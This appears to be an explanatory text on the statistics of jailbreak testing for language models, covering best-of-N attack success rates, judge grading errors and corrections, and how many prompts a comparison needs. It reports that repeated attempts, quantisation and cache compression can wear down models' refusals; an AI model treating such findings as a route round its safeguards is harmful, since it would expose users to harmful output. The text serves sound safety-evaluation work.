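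Which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM and text augmentation. ADV-LLM succeeded on more prompts with one attempt per prompt, but text augmentation had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of the prompts and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A ranking based on one attempt would mislead a developer whose attackers can retry as often as they like.

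In Larsen's data, 454 combinations of prompt and model produced at least one full compliance, and among these the median expected number of attempts until the first compliance was two. But they are only 13% of all combinations. A prompt that succeeds once in 200 attempts would usually produce no compliance in a sample of 20 responses, so the median leaves out most combinations in which the model rarely complies.

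### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running every prompt 1,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict the result from fewer attempts. They assume that the prompts' success rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, *α* and *β*. The density at a success rate of *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*α*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*β*−1</sup>, and the average success rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). When *α* is small, many prompts have success rates very close to zero.

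A prompt with success rate *p* survives *K* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of prompts that survive:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The approximation holds for large *K*, where *α* alone determines how quickly the model's resistance falls with further attempts.

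With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, the values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, the ASR is 9% with one attempt, 41% with ten, 74% with 100 and 89% with 1,000. If every prompt had the same 9% success rate, the ASR would be 61% with ten attempts and almost 100% with 100.

To apply the method, the testers make *m* attempts on each prompt and count the successes. They then choose the *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. Feng and colleagues got their best results by starting from the ASR that the testers actually observed after *m* attempts and using only *α* to project it forward:

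$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_K\approx(1-\mathrm{ASR}_m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With *α* = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave 40% as many prompts unbroken.

The simpler method of taking each prompt's observed success rate at face value underestimates the attack success rate (ASR), because it treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as one that never succeeds. A prompt that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

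Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 HarmBench prompts, using three attacks, two models and two judges. When they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt, SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the simple method by 12.04. Each prediction still needed 15,900 responses, a tenth as many as the full test. With only 40 prompts, SABER's average error rose to 2.9 points.

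The method's largest error across the 12 combinations was six points, for text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the measured figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, mostly by a small amount. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error in a safety estimate.

Predictions far beyond 1,000 attempts depend on an assumption about whether some prompts never succeed, which the data can hardly test. Under a Beta distribution, no prompt has a success rate of exactly zero, so every prompt eventually succeeds and the ASR approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues also give a version where a share *π* of the prompts never succeeds, so the ASR levels off at 1 − *π*. After 100 attempts, a prompt that never succeeds almost always looks the same as one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

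### Counting only repeated success

In CAS-eval, a procedure by Monteuuis and colleagues, a jailbreak counts only if the judge finds it harmful in all of *k* evaluations. If each evaluation has an independent probability *p* of a harmful verdict, the jailbreak passes with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all ten of ten evaluations about 35% of the time.

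The researchers tested four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The fall in attack success rate (ASR) is up to 30 percentage points in the paper's abstract, but in the detailed results it is 12 to 24 points when the number of evaluations rises from one to ten. For example, the ASR of an attack called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. According to the paper, the evaluation set had only ten prompts and each attack was run five times, so those two figures would correspond to 48 and 40 successes out of 50.

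Their conclusion that published ASRs are systematically inflated holds only if readers take an ASR to mean the share of jailbreaks that work every time. A single attempt gives an estimate of the average success rate that is not biased upwards, and an attacker usually needs only one success. The fall also disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. In this experiment, the stricter rule therefore mostly measured how consistent the judge was and provides little evidence about how consistently the models complied.

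Requiring repeated success makes more sense when a jailbreak must be reproducible, for example to check whether a fix works. ASR<sub>*K*</sub> with a realistic *K* is the relevant measure of the risk from an attacker who can retry.

### New prompts or more attempts

Testers who want to estimate the average success rate per attempt, and are limited to 1,000 responses, could use 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. The better choice depends on how much of the variation is between prompts and how much is between responses to the same prompt.

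Write *σ<sub>b</sub>*² for the variance of the success rates *p<sub>i</sub>* between prompts, and *σ<sub>w</sub>*² for the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), the variance within a prompt. With an overall success rate of *p*, the two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single attempt on a random prompt. In the invented test the total is 0.21, of which 0.16 is between prompts and 0.05 within them. *K* attempts average out only the part within prompts, so the variance of the measured rate is

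$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance, and applies the same split to the difference between two models' scores.

Kaya's data allow a rough calculation for a real safety test. For Llama-3.2-3B under prefilling, the variance within prompts was 0.091. The model complied with 30.6% of the prompts under greedy decoding. If it complied at about the same rate in the sampled runs, the total variance was 0.212, which leaves 0.121 between prompts. The table uses these figures to show how precise an estimate from 1,000 responses would be.

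| Prompts | Attempts per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 11.0 points |

If prompts cost nothing, the most precise design is always one attempt on each of as many prompts as possible. Near-duplicates, such as the maths variants that Qiu tested, do not count as new prompts. The table applies only to claims about requests in general. For a claim about the tested prompts alone, the variance between prompts does not add to the error, and all five designs have the same standard error of about one point.

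Once a team has used every prompt in its test set, it can only add attempts per prompt, and the benefit soon levels off. Even unlimited attempts cannot bring the variance below *σ<sub>b</sub>*²/*n*, so they reduce it by a factor of at most 1 + *σ<sub>w</sub>*²/*σ<sub>b</sub>*². In the Llama example this factor is 1.75, which makes a confidence interval about a quarter narrower. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the factor is 3, and four attempts per prompt cut the variance in half.

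Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this factor for coding problems rather than harmful requests. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems at a temperature of 0.3. The median factor was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. Models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average out. Treating each model's 495 runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves.

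Repeats become a good investment when prompts are expensive. Let *c* be the cost of adding a prompt, measured in responses. The total cost is *n*(*c* + *K*), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to (*c* + *K*)(*σ<sub>b</sub>*² + *σ<sub>w</sub>*²/*K*). Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

$$K^*=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

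With the Llama figures, generating two replies per prompt is better than generating one if a new prompt takes more than about 2.7 times the resources of a reply. Writing and checking a new harmful request by hand takes far more than that, and so does running a computationally heavy attack. The automated attack that Beyer and colleagues describe takes 256,000 forward passes per prompt, about as many as generating 1,000 replies of 250 tokens each. For that attack, the formula gives an optimum of about 27 replies per prompt. Testers usually generate only one, but the 26 extra replies would add less than 3% to the computation and cut the variance by about 41%.

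A team that makes only one attempt per prompt cannot separate the variance between prompts from the variance between attempts at the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating both with a pilot of two or three attempts per prompt before deciding how to use the rest of the budget.

### Variation that more attempts do not remove

Averaging over more samples reduces the error from random variation, but it does not remove differences caused by how the test was set up. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts test items, rewordings of a prompt and repeated runs as random variation, and temperature, the model and the scoring method as setup choices. For example, a thousand attempts at a temperature of 0.7 give a precise attack success rate (ASR) for that temperature, but the ASR at 1.0 may be different.

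Chance can also affect the result before testing begins, through fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. Fine-tuning also starts from a random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on harmless instruction data five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. They then tested every version on the same 440 harmful requests.

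In the case with the largest gap, one version of the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Random variation in the responses explains part of this gap. But even if the responses were as unpredictable as these rates allow, the compliance rates from five tests of a single model would typically span only about five percentage points, so the training seed probably contributed a good deal. More prompts or more attempts would measure each version more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much the versions differ. A paper that claims one dataset damages safety more than another therefore needs several fine-tuned models per dataset.

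Fine-tuning on these datasets made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so the main finding held up well. Smaller effects were less reliable. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team testing only one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite.

Testers also often ignore quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses. Storing the weights in 4 bits left the ASR unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher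 temperatures mostly made individual decisions less stable. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate of changed decisions reached 53.0% for the most affected model, although average ASRs moved only modestly. Quantisation and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

Kaya found that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can raise or lower its attack success rate (ASR). On 400 jailbreak prompts, compliance by Llama-3.2-3B fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Of the 67 prompts whose label changed, 54 went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way, whereas random changes would have split about evenly. Under prefilling, compliance by Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The average shift over six such copies of each model was close to zero, so the two shifts came from the particular way the software had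 rounded the weights.

Other forms of compression can do more damage. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested 11 models on 1,894 prompts after compressing the cache, where a model keeps intermediate results while it writes. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text barely changed. No number of bits was safe for all the models. Many people run compressed copies of models that the developer tested only in their original form, and Kaya recommends testing each copy against its original.

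## Grading errors that a larger sample does not remove

Testing more prompts, or making more attempts per prompt, reduces the random error in an attack success rate (ASR) but not the bias, which is error that pushes the result in the same direction every time the test is repeated. A judge that wrongly flags one in five harmless responses as harmful will do so at the same rate whether the test has 100 prompts or 10,000.

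Two properties of the judge determine the size of this bias. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful attempts that the judge labels as successes. Specificity is the share of truly failed attempts that it labels as failures. If the true ASR is *p*, the judge's successes include both the real ones it recognises and the failures it wrongly flags:

$$\text{observed ASR}=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$$

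Solving for *p* gives a correction:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed ASR}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags successes and failures equally often. No formula can correct the verdicts when *J* is 0, because they contain no information.

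### Ten thousand prompts and a wrong answer

In the invented 20-prompt test, the judge recognised five of the six harmful responses and wrongly flagged three of the 14 harmless ones. That is a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 78.6%. Suppose these are the judge's long-run rates, the true ASR is 30%, and a team tests 10,000 prompts once each. The expected result is

$$0.833\times0.30+0.214\times0.70=0.40$$

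with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 41%. The interval is very narrow, and it misses the true rate by nine points. A second team with 10,000 new prompts and the same judge would also get about 40%, which would look like a successful replication.

The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. It is 11.1 points with 100 prompts and 10.0 with 10,000, so using a hundred times as many prompts reduces the error by about one point.

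The same judge would understate the ASR of a very vulnerable model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, which is 56% for this judge. Models with a true ASR below that look more vulnerable than they are, and models above it look safer. If the error rates are the same for two models, the observed difference between them is the true difference multiplied by *J*, here 0.62.

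If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the correction would return 30%. In practice it has to estimate them by having people label some of the responses, and those estimates have sampling errors of their own. With *m*<sub>1</sub> labelled successes and *m*<sub>0</sub> labelled failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}$$

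where *a* is the observed ASR, *s*<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and *s*<sub>0</sub> the specificity. The table applies this formula to the 10,000-prompt test, with half of the human labels on successes and half on failures.

| Human-labelled responses | 95% interval for the corrected ASR |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10.4–49.6% |
| 200 | 20.1–39.9% |
| 1,000 | 25.4–34.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.5–32.5% |
| Error rates known exactly | 28.4–31.6% |

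With 200 labels, the corrected interval is about ten times as wide as the uncorrected one. Uncertainty about the specificity makes up 85% of the variance, and the 10,000 automatic verdicts only 2.5%, so testing a million prompts would hardly help. (Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments, which shift the intervals somewhat when there are few labels.)

### The error rates of real judges

Published error rates for safety judges vary widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses from HarmBench. A dedicated classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity), and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general-purpose language models had precisions of 81% to 94% but sensitivities of 6% to 65%.

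The observed ASR divided by the true ASR equals the judge's sensitivity divided by its precision. On these responses, the classifier would therefore overstate the ASR by about 17%, and each language model would understate it by at least a fifth. Maple and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their language-model judges, which mostly erred by marking safe responses as unsafe. A team can't know the direction of its judge's bias without checking.

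Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show that the direction of the error can also depend on the attack. They ran eight attacks on three small models with the same 50 requests, and graded the results with a keyword rule, a fine-tuned classifier and Qwen3. The attack that translates the request into a less common language scored 144 out of 150 under the keyword rule, 94 under the classifier and four under Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. The attack DeepInception scored lowest under the classifier, with no successes, compared with 56 under Qwen3. No single adjustment to the classifier's scores would make them match Qwen3's on both attacks.

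Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim statistical significance. This hardly affects the gap between judges, because they report that all three judges graded the same responses. It is a greater concern for the reversal on Vicuna, where changing the number and arrangement of attempts moved rewriting from 32 points ahead of DeepInception to 50 points behind. Still, with 50 prompts per result, that 82-point swing is about six times its standard error, so chance variation in the responses is unlikely to explain it. The experiment provides little evidence about which attack is better in general.

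Automated security tools have the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs large collections of attacks on a model and reports an ASR for each category. Its built-in judges are mostly keyword and pattern rules. They ran 25 attack categories on three models and had Grok-4.1 grade the same responses, about 23,000 in all. The built-in judge and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

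The team used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to find out which judge was right in those 22 categories. Grok agreed with it 89% of the time and the built-in judges 72%, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 may share some of Grok's mistakes, since both are language models. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Since the reference is wrong about 7% of the time, the 89% is only a rough estimate of Grok's accuracy, but the 17-point lead over the built-in judges is probably real.

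The paper also states that ASRs can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. This is an upper bound, because each range extends above and below the measured ASR by the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The ASR would change by that much only if all the disagreements went in the same direction, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on a much larger set of human labels, covering 6,642 responses from five attacks on four models. An automatic judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 22% as the harmless share.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The selection left out the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised, so this result doesn't show that safety judges are generally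 no better than chance. It does show how poorly the four judges handle the responses that decide whether an attack counts as successful.

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. In the paper's example, this moved the attack with the highest ASR to last place. The product is the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged. This equals sensitivity × the true rate *p*, so it is too low whenever the judge misses a harmful response. In the invented test, 40% × 5/8 gives 25%, but the true rate is 30%. Estimating the share the judge misses requires human labels for some of the responses it did not flag. The researchers had none because they considered collecting them too inefficient.

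Combining several judges does not reliably remove grading errors, because the judges can make the same mistakes. For several harmful requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. In the Garak study, a majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three.

### Rare events and repeated attempts

When the true rate is close to zero, the observed ASR is close to 1 − specificity. If a judge has a specificity of 99%, the observed ASR will be about 1% for a model that never complies. If the model complies once in 1,000 prompts, about 10 of every 11 responses flagged by the judge will be false alarms.

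Kadadekar (2026) encountered this problem while measuring a rare effect in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. The paper, accepted at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether processing requests in a batch changes which ones a model refuses. Automated scoring of 31,410 results from three small models found that batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the labels on ordinary capability questions.

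Kadadekar then had one reviewer read 63 candidate changes. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and the other 46 were automated scoring errors. The scoring could, for example, count a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, less than a third of the original figure. When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, batching no longer appeared to affect safety more than capability.

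Some of the effect was real. Kadadekar reran 55 of the candidates with standard server software and reproduced 22 label changes. No labels changed under a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch.

When flags are rare, reading every flagged case is a quick way to remove false alarms, since it takes 63 readings instead of 31,410. It does not catch misses. If the scoring rule gave the same label to a refusal and a compliant answer, nobody would have read that pair, so the corrected rate could still be too low.

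If one flagged response is enough for a prompt to count as a success, more attempts per prompt make false alarms more damaging. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful responses. With 50 attempts per prompt and independent errors, the measured ASR would be 39.5% for a model that never complied. In their own experiment with 100 attempts on unaltered requests, the ASR was 100% by the keyword rule, 50% by Qwen3 and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading.

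A judge's specificity on single responses is therefore a poor guide to its reliability in a test with many attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first, since they are less likely to all be false alarms.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) can support a conclusion about which model is safer or which attack is stronger only if the ASRs estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each ASR is a valid measurement of its quantity. Confidence intervals and significance tests do not show whether either condition holds.

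The first condition fails when the rules for counting a success differ. A study of 17 jailbreaks reported an 88% success rate for its best jailbreak on Llama 2, and less than 60% for most of the others. The best jailbreak had about 50 attempts per prompt, while the baseline without a jailbreak had one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 prompts to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. They used a different judge, so they don't claim that their 83% is directly comparable with the 88%. But much of the apparent advantage of the jailbreaks could come from the extra attempts.

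The second condition can fail even if everything about the test is identical, because the same judge may make different errors on different models. In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The observed ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These numbers imply the following error rates:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed ASR |
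|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 84% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 70% | 60% |

With 10,000 prompts per system, this 14-point gap would be about 20 standard errors wide, even though the systems do not really differ. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem either, since it is 80% for both.

They also cite a real case in which the developers of one attack noticed that their judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The same paper gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a language-model judge, which reverses the two models' ranking.

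A defender of ASR comparisons has a good reply when the gap is large. If two models have the same true ASR, the gap that the judge creates is

$$p\times(\text{difference in sensitivity})+(1-p)\times(\text{difference in false-alarm rate})$$

where the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two differences. The 74-point gap between DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's test could come from the judge alone only if one of its error rates differed by at least 74 points between the models. That is very unlikely for a procedure that included some human checking. Chouldechova and colleagues present their conditions as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, which leaves room for an imperfect measurement to support a conclusion about a large difference.

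The reply is weaker for the ten-point gap between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since error rates could easily differ by that much. It also depends on knowing something about the judge. As the translation attack shows, a keyword rule can wrongly flag almost every response to one attack and almost none to another, so even a very large gap can be an artefact if the judge hasn't been checked.

Someone defending the result can also narrow the claim. "This judge flagged more responses from model A than from model B" is true whatever the judge's errors are, though few people would find it useful. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests meant only to show that a harmful response is possible, for which one verified example is enough. Unequal numbers of attempts are also defensible if the stated question is what an attacker can achieve with a given budget and one attack uses less of it per try.

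### How many human labels a correction needs

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 human labels are enough for a corrected interval less than ten points wide, given a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an observed rate of 30%. This case is unusually favourable because a judge with that specificity would report 30% for a model that never complied. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the observed rate is 50%, the formula above requires almost 900 labels, split evenly between successes and failures.

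People could get an equally narrow interval by labelling about 340 randomly chosen responses without using the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming an unlimited supply of automatic verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than the same number of direct human labels only when both exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, it is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%, which excludes most models that refuse nearly everything. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

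A newer method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the labels. People label a random sample of the test responses, and the estimate is

$$\text{human rate in the sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the full test}-\text{judge's rate in the sample})$$

If the sample happens to contain a larger share of harmful responses than the full test, the judge will usually flag a larger share of it too, and the second term lowers the estimate. The weight *λ* is chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the 10,000-prompt example, 200 random labels give a margin of error of about 9 points with the Rogan-Gladen correction, 6.4 with human labels alone and 5.2 with prediction-powered inference. Adding the judge's verdicts therefore reduces the margin of error as much as about 100 extra human labels would.

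The two corrections rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of successes differs between the labelled responses and the test responses, as can happen when a team reuses labelled responses from an earlier model. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption outside AI safety, using 164 human-labelled pairs of peer-review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Its confidence intervals account for the uncertainty in both error rates, but not for the possibility that the rates vary across the pairs.

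*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly when the judge's error rates differ between models. The test compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of labels for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49.

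Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends labelling responses from every model in a comparison and reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals. If *J* is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a better formula.

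## How many prompts it takes to compare two models, two defences or two studies

Most safety claims are comparisons. A developer reports that a new model refuses more than the old one, a research team that its defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR), or a re-test finds a smaller gap than the original study did. Comparisons need more prompts than single measurements because both rates have a sampling error and the difference between them is often small. Testers need several thousand prompts per model to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts from one that does so for 0.5%, even with a perfect judge, and grading errors increase that number. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT together contain 1,233 prompts.

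### The formula for two proportions

Suppose two models have true ASRs of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and each is tested on its own set of *n* prompts. The variances of the two measured rates add, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]/*n*. In the usual test, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

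If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would land below the threshold by chance, and the power would be only 50%. For a power of 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting the difference equal to *z<sub>α</sub>* + *z<sub>β</sub>* standard errors and solving for *n* gives

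$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\quad\text{prompts per model}$$

Here *z<sub>β</sub>* is 0.84, and *z<sub>α</sub>* is 1.96 for a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. For a one-sided test, *z<sub>α</sub>* is 1.645, but the test can detect a difference in only one direction, which the testers must choose in advance. For ASRs of 50% and 40%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, so a two-sided test needs 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or 385 prompts per model.

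| True rates | Two-sided test | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 per model | 303 per model |
| 10% and 5% | 432 per model | 341 per model |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 per model | 3,679 per model |

The last two rows both describe a halving, but the rarer harm takes more than ten times as many prompts. The number of harmful responses is nearly the same in both cases, at 43 to 47 from the worse model and about half as many from the better one. If a test is likely to produce only a handful of harmful responses from each model, it can't reliably detect a halving, no matter how many refusals it also produces.

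The formula also gives the minimum detectable effect of a test whose size is already fixed. For ASRs near 50%, this is about 28 percentage points with 50 prompts per model, 20 with 100, 9 with 500 and 6 with 1,000. A difference 70% as large still comes out significant about half the time.

### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs calculated the statistical power of eight widely used evaluation suites, assuming that an old model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and a new one to 0.5%. For each suite size, Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of results and counted how often a one-sided test showed a significant improvement.

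None of the suites reached 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench. It was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the old model would produce about five harmful responses on average and the new one between two and three, and a developer who had halved the harm rate would fail to show it more than three times out of four.

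These percentages differ only because the suites have different numbers of prompts, so they do not rank the suites by quality. XSTest's prompts are harmless, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures a harm rate. Kaur acknowledges this, and justifies putting all eight suites on one scale by saying that people cite them to support the same kind of claim.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1%. When Kaur started from a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power. By the formula, detecting a fall from 8% to 4% with a one-sided test takes 433 prompts per model, which AdvBench has and HarmBench narrowly lacks. Since many attacks succeed far more often than 8% of the time, the audit is mainly a problem for tests of models that refuse nearly everything. (Kaur separately works out what a test with no harmful responses can prove, which is an easier task at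 a 1% harm rate.)

Kaur's simulation treats every response as an independent trial. If prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, even a correlation of 0.1 within groups gives a design effect of 1.9. AdvBench would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the requirement of 3,679 prompts would rise to about 7,000. The simulation also draws the two models' results independently, as if each model had its own prompts. In practice, testers usually give both models the same prompts, which allows a more powerful test.

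### Testing both models on the same prompts

Some prompts are more likely to succeed than others against almost any model. If two models get different prompts, one may happen to get more of the prompts that tend to succeed. Giving both models the same prompts prevents this and lets testers compare the models prompt by prompt.

The standard method is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It excludes the prompts on which both models complied or both refused, since these do not show which model is more vulnerable. Each remaining prompt succeeded on only one model, and if the models are equally vulnerable, that model is equally likely to be A or B. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

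Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 prompts against model A and on 30 of the same 100 against model B. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.14. The paired result depends on how far the successes overlap:

| | Both comply | Only A | Only B | Both refuse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap | 28 | 12 | 2 | 58 | 0.013 |
| Small overlap | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0.10 |

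If *d* is the share of prompts on which the models' results differ, the number of prompts needed is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[\,d-(p_1-p_2)^2\,\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A paired comparison needs about 102 prompts in the first row of the table, where *d* is 14%, and 228 in the second, where *d* is 30%. An unpaired comparison needs about 353 prompts per model.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured how much pairing saves on real data, using 40 comparisons among five small open models on four capability benchmarks. The paired formula required fewer questions than the unpaired one in every comparison, by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4 (median 2.15). The factor is about 1/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' results on the same question.

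Kotawala also describes a faulty shortcut, which multiplies the sample size for estimating a single proportion by 1 − *ρ*. The result is about half the correct number because it leaves out the second model's variance. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

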